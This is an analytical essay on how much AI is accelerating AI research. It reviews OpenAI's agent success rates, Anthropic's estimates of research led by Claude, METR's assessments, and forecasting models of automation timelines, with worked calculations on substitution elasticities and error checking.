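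METR is considering other designs, but each has a drawback. If it randomly assigned each developer to work with or without AI on all tasks, developers would have less reason to withhold particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join. Finding people willing to be in the control group also gets harder as AI becomes more useful. If the researchers set the tasks, as Noy and Zhang did for the writers, the work would be less realistic.

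### What OpenAI's agents finish by themselves

The newest evidence on AI research comes mainly from the records of the companies that build the models, which cover real research with current models but have no control group. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) describes how the company's own researchers use coding agents. Its subtitle, "the jagged frontier", is a phrase from the consultant trial.

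EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main figures, which are estimates of how often agents working without human intervention completed the tasks researchers gave them. The estimates cover two lengths of task, measured by how long a person would need.

| Estimated time for a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
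| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended heavily on the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded without help on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but on 25% of tasks that involved writing model-serving code, which runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users.

The agents' other attempts may still have been useful. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the agents as failing 75% of the serving tasks, but that 75% would include any task an agent finished after a researcher corrected it once. Such help is common. In an earlier report from September, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI found that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

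For the September report, OpenAI judged success with an "agentic classifier", an AI agent that sorts cases into categories. It counted only tasks whose real outcome it could determine. The hours were also estimates, since nobody had timed a person doing the same work. OpenAI updated its method before comparing March and October, so the success rates in the two reports are not directly comparable.

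Leaving out uncertain outcomes could bias the measured success rate in either direction. An analysis that may have overlooked something is harder to judge than a program that either runs or crashes. If agents are worse at tasks that are hard to judge, leaving those tasks out makes the success rate too high. But a researcher who uses a good answer and moves on may also leave no record that it worked, and leaving out those cases makes the rate too low.

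### How changes in delegation blur the trend

Researchers change what they ask agents to do, so the doubling from 23% to 46% may not come entirely from better agents. Suppose that agents succeed on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and never improve. If researchers learn which tasks to hand over, and easy tasks grow from 10% of what they delegate in March to 40% in October, the overall success rate rises from 26% to 44%.

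As agents improve, researchers may also give them harder work, which lowers the success rate and hides some of the improvement. Comparing tasks of similar length helps, but two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

According to OpenAI's September report, researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks, which would tend to hold the success rate down. But agents were also producing much more output for monitoring training runs, the work they do best, which would tend to push it up. Nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger, and OpenAI cautions that the figures don't isolate the change in the agents' capabilities. The agents almost certainly improved, since more capable models came out during those months, but the doubling is a poor estimate of how much.

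### Agent activity and what researchers say it is worth

OpenAI also reports that by mid-August 2026, agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organization. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher's daily use of agents would have cost more than $600 in August and $2,400 in October. At the 90th percentile, the October figure was $23,000.

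In the first of these figures, an agent that makes no progress for eight hours counts as much as one that solves a hard problem. The dollar amounts also rise when researchers switch to a more expensive model. The number of experiments per researcher, which is a closer measure of actual research, reached a record in August. But experiments need computing power, and OpenAI had also bought a lot more of it since 2025.

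Demand for technical help from colleagues is a less ambitious measure but easier to interpret. OpenAI researchers used to post requests for help in an internal channel, and several teams held office hours for people whose experiments had broken. Posts and attendance have both fallen, and one team has stopped holding office hours. OpenAI doesn't believe the questions moved to another channel run by people. Agents seem to have taken over much of this troubleshooting, which saves time for both the people who ask and those who used to answer.

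OpenAI also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its staff. If a team's output is proportional to its size, the second answer implies that agents make each person about 1.67 times as productive (1 ÷ 0.6). But the question was hypothetical, and the developers in Becker and colleagues' study also believed, mistakenly, that AI was speeding them up. The researchers may well be right, since the tools are now far better, but their impressions aren't enough to show it.

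### From an agent's success to a researcher's time

An agent's success rate measures what the AI does alone, while the trials of writers, consultants and developers measured the difference AI makes to a person's results, often called uplift. An AI can complete much of a task alone and still slow down the people who use it. Becker and colleagues had preliminary evidence that agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core code for tasks in several of the projects from their developer trial, although the agents left out documentation and tests. In the trial itself, developers took longer when they were allowed to use AI than when they were not.

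A simple model shows why. Suppose a task takes a researcher *T* minutes by hand, and that instructing an agent and checking its work takes *c* minutes. The agent succeeds with probability *p*, and when it fails the researcher discards its work and does the task by hand. Then

average time saved = *p* × *T* − *c*

The table applies this to a three-hour task, using three of OpenAI's success rates and two invented values for *c*. A minus sign means the researcher loses time by using the agent.

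| Agent succeeds in | 79% | 46% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes to instruct and check | 112 minutes | 53 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 90 minutes to instruct and check | 52 minutes | −7 minutes | −45 minutes |

An agent that fails three times out of four is still worth trying if its work is quick to check, but slow checks make even an agent that succeeds almost half the time not worth trying. OpenAI's figures give the success rates but not the time spent on instructions and checks, so nobody can calculate the uplift from them. The figures also don't include how often researchers accepted incorrect work, which would take up more time later.

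The model is too pessimistic in some ways. A failed attempt may contain a useful half-finished program, and a researcher can do other work while the agent runs. The consultants in the data-science trial gained a lot from an AI model that could not finish their tasks alone.

In other ways it is too optimistic. A researcher who monitors a training run for four hours may look at it for five minutes every half hour, so an agent that takes over frees much less than four hours of attention. Some of the tasks are probably ones nobody would have done without an agent, so doing these with an agent saves no time, although the results may be useful.

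### How much of the research Claude leads

In September 2026, Anthropic published an estimate that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The company based the estimate on ratings by its own models.

An AI's share of projects led can rise because it takes over people's work or because it does additional work. If Anthropic's staff led 100 projects in February and still led 100 later, while Claude led 35 extra ones, Claude's share would be 26% (35 ÷ 135) without any drop in the number people led. How much the extra projects sped up research would depend on their value. The ratings may also be wrong, because a model that judges who led a project may credit whoever wrote the most text rather than whoever made the decisions.

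METR has tried to measure how much AI R&D has accelerated at Anthropic, using the company's internal information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help competitors. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, on a combined measure of benchmark scores, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3, and the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025.

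METR believes that AI probably caused much of the acceleration, but has no decisive evidence. It compared Anthropic only with its own past, and growth in computing power or staff could also have contributed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could account for such influences in the customer-support study because other agents were still waiting for the assistant, but METR cannot compare Anthropic with an otherwise identical company that lacks Claude.

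### Tasks that no computer can mark

METR also tests models without human users. Its best-known measure is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks across successive models. METR times people on a large set of tasks, mostly software ones, and estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model's chance of success falls to a set level, usually 50% or 80%. A model with a four-hour horizon at 50% completes about half of the tasks that take a person four hours. This doesn't mean that the model works for four hours or that it can do every four-hour task.

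In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues updated these tests for METR in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. They added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones that depend on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work, and METR staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

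The models did better on coding, perhaps partly because of how companies train them. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer, as it can for much of coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choosing a research direction, where success is hard to define and may take months to become clear.

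OpenAI's records are consistent with this. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what its agents wrote, and people still decided which ideas to pursue. But researchers may keep those decisions because they enjoy them or feel responsible for them, so low use is not good evidence of low ability. The evaluation-design test is better evidence, because METR asked the models to do the work and experts judged the result. It doesn't show whether researchers would design better evaluations with a model's help, since they might find a good idea even in a list of bad designs.

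Models also seem to do much better on tests than in daily work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons based on benchmarks with horizons calculated from OpenAI's and Google's internal records. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark horizon for the same models is 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records and 41 times as long as the one from Google's. Naam argues that benchmarks favor tasks with a clear pass or fail, while real work is messier.

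That explanation is plausible, but the ratios are rough. Naam did not have METR's measurements for these models, so he estimated their horizons from a more general index of benchmark scores. The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to tasks that can't be completed. If a fifth of the tasks researchers delegate are impossible or too vague for anyone to complete, an agent could do the rest perfectly and still barely reach 80% on tasks of any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

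### How this unevenness compares with the consultants'

In *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Toner traces this use of "jagged" to the consultant trial, but the word's meaning has shifted. Dell'Acqua and colleagues defined the frontier by whether AI improved or worsened people's work. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) use the word to describe how a model can be expert at some hard tasks and poor at some that most people find simple. OpenAI's 79% and 25% are uneven in this second sense. They show that agents seldom finish writing code for serving models without help, not that agents make researchers worse at writing it.

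The figures also don't show that the two kinds of work are about equally hard for people. The frontier was surprising in the consultant trial because the tasks on either side of it were similarly hard. Writing code that serves a model to millions of users may be harder than watching for problems in a training run.

However, OpenAI's data cover a wide range of work that researchers wanted done, so they give a better indication than the consultant trial of how often AI fails. They leave out tasks that researchers thought weren't worth giving to an agent. If researchers judge this at all well, agents would do worse across all the researchers' work than on the tasks they are given.

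AI also did harm in different ways in the two trials where it made results worse. On the brand case, the consultants with GPT-4 finished early, and more of them got the answer wrong. The developers finished late, but their code was about as good as usual. They rejected most of the AI's suggestions, and other contributors held their code to a high standard before accepting it into the project. An unreliable AI mostly slows people down if they check its work thoroughly, but it makes their work less accurate if they don't.

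Software is easier to check thoroughly than most work, but the evaluations METR asked for are more like the consultants' memos, whose flaws are harder to spot. A badly designed evaluation can run without an error and produce a neat table of scores, and only someone who knows what it should have measured will notice that the scores are worthless.

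## What the unevenness implies for forecasts of faster research

Forecasts of how much AI will speed up research have to combine activities that AI speeds up a lot with others that it hardly affects. For example, a team might spend half its time running experiments and half deciding which ones to run. If AI makes running experiments 5 times as fast and deciding 1.2 times as fast, work that used to take 100 hours now takes about 52, with 10 spent running experiments and 42 deciding. The team is then about 1.9 times as fast, well below the 3.1 given by averaging the two speedups.

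This is the time-share formula, which assumes that the team needs the two activities in fixed proportions. In practice, one can often partly replace the other. If experiments become very quick to run, a team may try 50 ideas instead of thinking hard about which five are best. The higher the elasticity of substitution, the better extra experiments make up for less thinking.

If the team also divides its time in the best possible way, then for an elasticity σ

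speed-up = (½ × 5^(σ − 1) + ½ × 1.2^(σ − 1))^(1 ÷ (σ − 1))

At an elasticity of 1, this becomes the square root of 5 × 1.2. The table also shows the result if the team keeps spending half its time on each activity.

| Elasticity | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time stays divided in half | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 2.8 | 3.1 |
| Team moves its time | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 3.1 | 5.0 |

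The same two gains can therefore make the team anywhere from 1.2 to 5 times as fast. When the elasticity is below 1, the team does best by moving time to deciding, the slow activity, which takes up 81% of its time with fixed proportions. When the elasticity is above 1, the team does best by moving time to running experiments, the fast activity. At an elasticity of 2, it spends 81% of its time on them.

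Demirer and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for software developers would put the team near the low end. But that figure measures how code and human work combine into released software, and research may be more flexible.

### What the models assume

Davidson (2026) works at Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In *Updates from METR report*, he describes the loop that forecasters are trying to model. Better AI supplies more research labor, more labor raises total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. In his account, substitution matters most at the step from labor to total effort, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas.

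The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) is one of the most detailed public models of this loop. The same group wrote AI 2027, a scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence within a year. The model divides coding into many tasks and automates more of them as AI improves. It assumes these tasks substitute only slightly for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of about a third.

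The model then takes the square root of the total coding labor, because programmers each get less done when many work in parallel. It combines the result with computing power to get the rate of experiments, using a higher elasticity of about 0.866. Finally, it multiplies that rate by "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them.

If AI quadruples coding labor, taking the square root gives a doubling. Under the simplifying assumption that labor and computing power count equally, and with computing power unchanged, the team runs 1.4 times as many experiments. If AI also improves research taste by 20%, research effort rises to about 1.7 times its old level.

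The model multiplies by taste, so doubling taste doubles research effort no matter how scarce computing power is. The fastest scenarios depend on this generous assumption. The AI Futures Project expects coding to matter less as experiments run short of computing power, so taste would have to drive any later explosion.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) assumes no substitution between tasks. Its model still produces large speed-ups, because people move to whatever AI can't do. If AI automates a share *f* of the tasks, the labor available for each remaining task is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − *f*). With half of the tasks automated, each remaining task gets twice as many people. With 99% automated, each gets 100 times as many, assuming they have the right skills and don't get in one another's way.

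That model combines labor and computing power with an elasticity of 1, as does a formula by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, gives Greenblatt's formula as

software progress = labor^0.55 × computing power^0.45

Under this formula, if researchers become 1.7 times as productive, progress becomes only 1.3 times as fast. Making progress 1.7 times as fast without extra computing power would take 2.6 times as much labor.

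The assumed elasticity matters most when AI labor becomes abundant. If labor and computing power count equally and computing power is fixed, unlimited labor can speed up research by at most

ceiling = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Elasticity | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.866 | 1 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible speed-up | 1.3 | 2 | 8 | 88 | No limit |

The evidence is far from settling which column is right. The AI Futures Model gives a 90% range of 2 to 201 for the effect of unlimited coding labor.

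Two older models, Davidson's "full takeoff model" and GATE, from the research group Epoch AI, work differently. They split research on software and hardware into tasks and estimate how much more "effective compute" it takes to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating them all. Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra computing power. According to the AI Futures Project, GATE's median settings predict artificial general intelligence in 2034. Davidson's model originally predicted 2040, but with newer data on computing power and algorithms it predicts the late 2020s or early 2030s.

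The final step in the loop turns research effort into better AI. The AI Futures Model and METR's simple model both use an equation associated with the economist Charles Jones, in which ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones:

growth rate of software efficiency = research effort ÷ efficiency^β

With β at 1, every doubling of efficiency halves the growth that a given effort produces. Growth still accelerates if the better AI more than doubles research effort in the meantime, but slows if effort less than doubles.

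Self-reinforcing acceleration can produce very early forecast dates. If the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of doublings fits into two years. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) uses similar reasoning to note that a naive extrapolation of METR's findings at Anthropic implies superintelligence within a year. Her argument depends on how β compares with the research effort each improvement adds, and METR's estimate of the current speed isn't enough to make that comparison.

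### From a measured speed-up to a date

These forecasts use randomized trials quite directly. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) forecasts when an AI company would rather dismiss its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It starts with how many times as fast AI makes coding today, subtracts 1, and assumes the remainder keeps doubling at a steady pace until coding is 20 times as fast.

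Kokotajlo's central estimate in August 2026 was that AI made coding twice as fast and that the speedup minus one doubled every five months. For coding to become 20 times as fast, that quantity has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

He treated the 1.04 figure from METR's second developer trial as roughly a lower bound. At the high end, Anthropic's own staff estimated in April that AI made them about 4 times as fast. The table applies the same calculation to these figures. The ten-month column is a hypothetical slower case.

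| Coding speed-up today | Doubles every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 10 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | March 2029 | April 2030 | January 2034 |
| 2 | November 2027 | May 2028 | March 2030 |
| 4 | May 2027 | September 2027 | November 2028 |

The trial and the survey give very different estimates of today's speed-up, but at a five-month doubling time the dates they imply for full automation of coding are only about two and a half years apart. A forecaster who assumes exponential growth can therefore accept a disappointing trial result and still expect full automation soon. The growth rate matters at least as much as today's speed-up, and no trial has measured it. To do so, researchers would have to repeat the same experiment with successive models, and METR had difficulty when it tried this because developers would not work without AI.

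The growth rate in the forecast rests partly on surveys. Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding 1.25 times in one survey and 4 times in another seven months later. If people overestimated by the same factor each time, the trend would be little affected, but that factor may grow if people become more enthusiastic as the tools improve. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and concluded that a staff survey in it provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR cited the small sample, the coarse questions and their framing, and its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

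In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, mainly because METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about 1.9 times as fast as before. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. That is about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, so the forecasters put the AI-driven speed-up at 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

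All of the forecasters now think it likely that AI able to replace every human researcher at an AI company will arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down. They ran the AI Futures Model with its existing settings and selected the simulated futures in which the speed-up reached 1.7 in November 2026. The median arrival date in those futures was February 2027. Also requiring a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 made the dates later, because growth was then less steep. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

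Selecting runs this way makes the result very sensitive to the 1.7 figure. Only the model's most explosive runs reach that speed so early, and they also tend to grow fastest afterwards. METR would not have been surprised by a total acceleration as low as 1.3. If that were the true figure, most of the selected runs would be the wrong ones.

### Do the slowest activities set the pace?

Charles Jones has argued that production depends on its weak links. When activities are poor substitutes for one another, the ones that improve least determine how much the whole improves. In the imaginary research team, making experiments instant instead of 5 times as fast would raise the overall speed-up from 1.9 times to only 2.4 times, because deciding what to run would still take 42 hours.

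Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, makes a similar argument about AI companies. He thinks many leading researchers expect AI to surpass them because they see how quickly it is improving at engineering. He agrees that models will be superhuman at programming large clusters of chips within a few years. But he expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models dramatically different in kind, and he expects good ideas to be worth more than good execution.

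The best reply is that weak links can improve too. If AI made deciding 2 times as fast instead of 1.2 times, the team's overall speed-up would rise from 1.9 to 2.9, a bigger gain than instant experiments would bring. In preliminary tests by P-Zero Research, Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. But those tests used tasks with verifiable answers, and when models designed evaluations for METR's staff, the staff judged none of them useful. So AI has probably improved at some of the judgment that research needs but lags on the rest.

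Davidson offers a more direct test of the weak-links argument. Extra labor has already sped up research at Anthropic about twofold without computing power limiting the gain, and he thinks this rules out the strongest bottleneck views he has seen economists endorse. The table of ceilings supports him, because with an elasticity of 0.25, unlimited labor could speed up research only 1.3 times, well below 1.7.

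However, his test requires that the acceleration came from labor and not extra computing power. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more computing power. Once he allows for this, AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration instead of 80%.

Greenblatt's formula shows how this can happen. If computing power had grown as usual, Anthropic would have needed 3.2 times as much labor to make progress 1.9 times as fast. With twice that computing power (a hypothetical figure), it would have needed only 1.8 times as much labor. The extra labor and the extra computing power would then each have made progress about 1.4 times as fast on their own.

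A speed-up of 1.4 from labor is above the ceiling of 1.3, though not by much given how uncertain METR's estimate is. It is well below the ceiling of 2 for an elasticity of 0.5. If that were the true elasticity, further gains from labor would soon run out. Davidson accepts this possibility. He always found later bottlenecks more plausible than immediate ones, and the METR report does little to change his view of the later ones.

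Some evidence suggests that the ceiling is higher than 2. If it were 2, a speed-up of 1.7 would take nearly six times as much labor, and people at the company should have noticed each addition of labor helping less. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw neither bottlenecks nor strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. But a company that keeps buying computing power might not notice a shortage that would appear if it stopped.

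The dispute over computing power also affects whether Anthropic has met the threshold in its safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, the company reaches it when progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and when automation is a plausible cause rather than growth in computing power or other inputs. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and Cotra believes it already has. If Tadepalli is right, the second condition is much harder to satisfy, although Anthropic may have bought the computing power because AI had made that power more useful.

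### When the users are experts

In several of the trials, the strongest workers gained least. Leading AI companies hire mainly from the top of their field, so a forecaster who applied a trial's average gain to their staff might predict a gain that doesn't exist. Experienced developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly when allowed to use AI, which also suggests that highly skilled workers might not gain.

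This is a good reason not to apply the early averages to research, but how good depends on what the AI supplies. The support assistant mostly suggested what the best support workers already knew. A coding agent that builds and runs an experiment overnight lets even an expert get more done, because the best researchers also have limited time for programming.

Agents may therefore help experts most. If a leading researcher's ideas are worth 3.7 times as much as a typical researcher's, and agents let each test one more idea a week, the leading researcher gains 3.7 times as much. The AI Futures Model uses the same ratio for the gap between a median researcher and one in the top 0.1%. This would be the opposite of the skill levelling seen among the writers, because the agent takes over the part of the work at which experts have no special advantage.

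The AI Futures Model assumes that AI's effect on research taste will be closer to what the early trials found. AI first replaces the researchers with the worst taste and leaves the best unaffected, so the company's average taste rises slowly. The average rises quickly only when AI surpasses the best researchers and everyone relies on it. The model may underestimate how far off this faster rise is, because a few leading researchers often set the direction for a whole company, so their taste matters more than its weight in an average.

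The argument that agents help experts is stronger than the evidence for it. METR's second developer trial, run after agents became available, showed signs of a speed-up, but METR considers the result unreliable. Agents also still need someone to give them a sensible task and notice when they have failed, and experts and novices differ a lot in these skills.

### Assistance and automation

In the trials, a person remained responsible for each task, whereas forecasts are mostly about a later stage, when AI does whole tasks without anyone's help. This difference can greatly change how much AI speeds up research. A researcher who spends 20 minutes instructing and checking an AI on a two-hour task can do it at most six times as fast, however good the AI gets. If nobody has to instruct or check the AI, the researcher's time on the task falls to zero, and a company can run as many copies as its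 computers allow.

In METR's simple model, the largest gains could come late. With the 0.55 from Greenblatt's formula, automating half of the tasks speeds up research 1.5 times, automating 90% speeds it up 3.5 times, and automating 99% speeds it up nearly 13 times. A trial run when half of the tasks are automated would correctly measure a modest gain but provide very little evidence of how much automating the last tasks would add.

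However, companies move from assistance to automation gradually. In the same review of Anthropic's risk report, METR criticized the company's argument for overlooking the possibility that AI greatly speeds up research before fully automating it. Speed-ups before full automation also bring later milestones closer. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project changed its forecast for full coding automation to a date three to five years later, largely because its new model predicted smaller speed-ups before that point.

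Trials are also the best evidence on when a company can safely stop checking an AI's work. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time but doesn't flag its failures, the task is not really automated, because someone must still check every result to find the one in 20 that is wrong. The consultants and recruiters in the earlier trials were poor at deciding which AI answers to trust. If researchers are no better, companies will either keep checking for longer than forecasters assume or stop too early and build on mistakes.

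The difference between assistance and automation is a strong reason not to treat a trial's result as an upper limit on future speed-ups. But it gives little reason to ignore trials when forecasting the next year or two, because people will presumably still check much of the work.

### Mistakes that nobody notices

Some research has a clear measure of success. A team trying to make a model train faster can measure the training time and see when an idea doesn't help. Alignment research, which aims to make AI systems reliably do what their developers intend, often lacks such a measure. If a test finds no hidden goals in a model, the model may be safe or the test may not work.

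A calculation with invented figures shows how much this could matter. A project has ten steps, and its result is sound only if every step is right. Without AI, people make an unnoticed mistake in 2% of steps, so 82% of projects are sound. With AI, they finish twice as many projects, but the AI gets 10% of steps wrong. They catch 90% of these errors if the work has a clear score and 20% if it does not.

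| | Without AI | AI, clear score | AI, no clear score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnoticed mistakes per step | 2% | 1% | 8% |
| Share of projects that are sound | 82% | 90% | 43% |
| Sound projects, compared with no AI | 1.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |

In both cases the team would report that AI had doubled its output. But on work without a clear score, the number of sound results would rise only slightly, and the team could not tell them apart from the many unsound ones. Later projects that build on the unsound results would also go wrong.

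Training may add to the difference. According to Newsroom America's summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*, the central question is how far AI's progress on work that a computer can check carries over to other work. If it carries over poorly, AI will make more mistakes on the tasks where people are less likely to catch them.

One reply is that each field includes both kinds of work. Much alignment research is ordinary engineering, such as running evaluations or building a monitor that has to catch known examples of bad behavior. Making models more capable also requires judgment about which results will hold at a larger scale. Alignment researchers can also use AI to look for flaws in one another's work, and finding a flaw is sometimes much easier than avoiding it.

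Those points reduce the expected gap between the fields but probably don't remove it. No trial has compared how much AI speeds up alignment research with how much it speeds up other AI research, so the argument rests on general findings about checking and on METR's few open-ended tasks. Even a modest gap would be important if the forecasts for 2027 are right. Lifland and colleagues believe companies are not on track to align an AI that can replace their researchers, and they call for a pause or a substantially slower pace. If AI doubles the speed of capability research and barely helps with alignment research, waiting for AI to solve alignment would leave it further behind.

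### How earlier forecasts turned out

In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what had happened (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). He found that the public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and assuming that what they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have produced good forecasts.

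| Question | Whose forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, at the end of 2026 | Todd | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, at the end of 2026 | Most forecasters | 3 hours | Reached in April 2026 |
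| Share of work tasks done with AI's help at the end of 2025 | Most forecasters | 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts on the two benchmarks were higher than most people's but still far too low. The largest miss was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. He had given a 7% chance of this happening by the end of 2027.

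He partly blames caution that looks reasonable. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. Cotra (2026) describes nearly the same mistake in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 she expected that by the end of the year the best model would complete half of the software tasks that take a person 24 hours. Within weeks, Claude Opus 4.6 was estimated at about 12 hours, although the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66, and she concluded that her forecast was much too conservative.

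The timing of Todd's comparison biases it. In September, we can already know that a forecast for December 2026 was too low, but not that it was too high. For example, his own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies may still prove too optimistic. The misses on benchmarks are far too large for this bias to explain, but the results for forecasts that were closer may change by January.

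Most of the questions forecasters did worst on also have a clear score. But Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now. That fits the small effects on pay in Denmark and on finished output at the software firms.

People who concluded from a failed task that AI would stay bad at it were usually wrong, often within a year, but those who expected better scores to take a long time to change whole companies and economies have been right so far. A trial tests the AI available at one moment, so it is poor evidence about where the frontier will be in two years. But it also shows how people check, coordinate and approve work, and those habits change much more slowly.

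Research at an AI company lies between a benchmark and an economy, and the AI Futures Project probably has the best record of forecasts about it. Its AI 2027 scenario initially ran somewhat ahead of actual progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress was at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August the group had raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%.

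Their more cautious model of December 2025 underestimated progress. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for full coding automation moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 because coding agents had improved faster than expected. By August his median was November 2027. If METR's estimate for Anthropic is right, the AI-driven speed-up is now five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, and the group made its forecasts worse by expecting smaller speed-ups before full automation.
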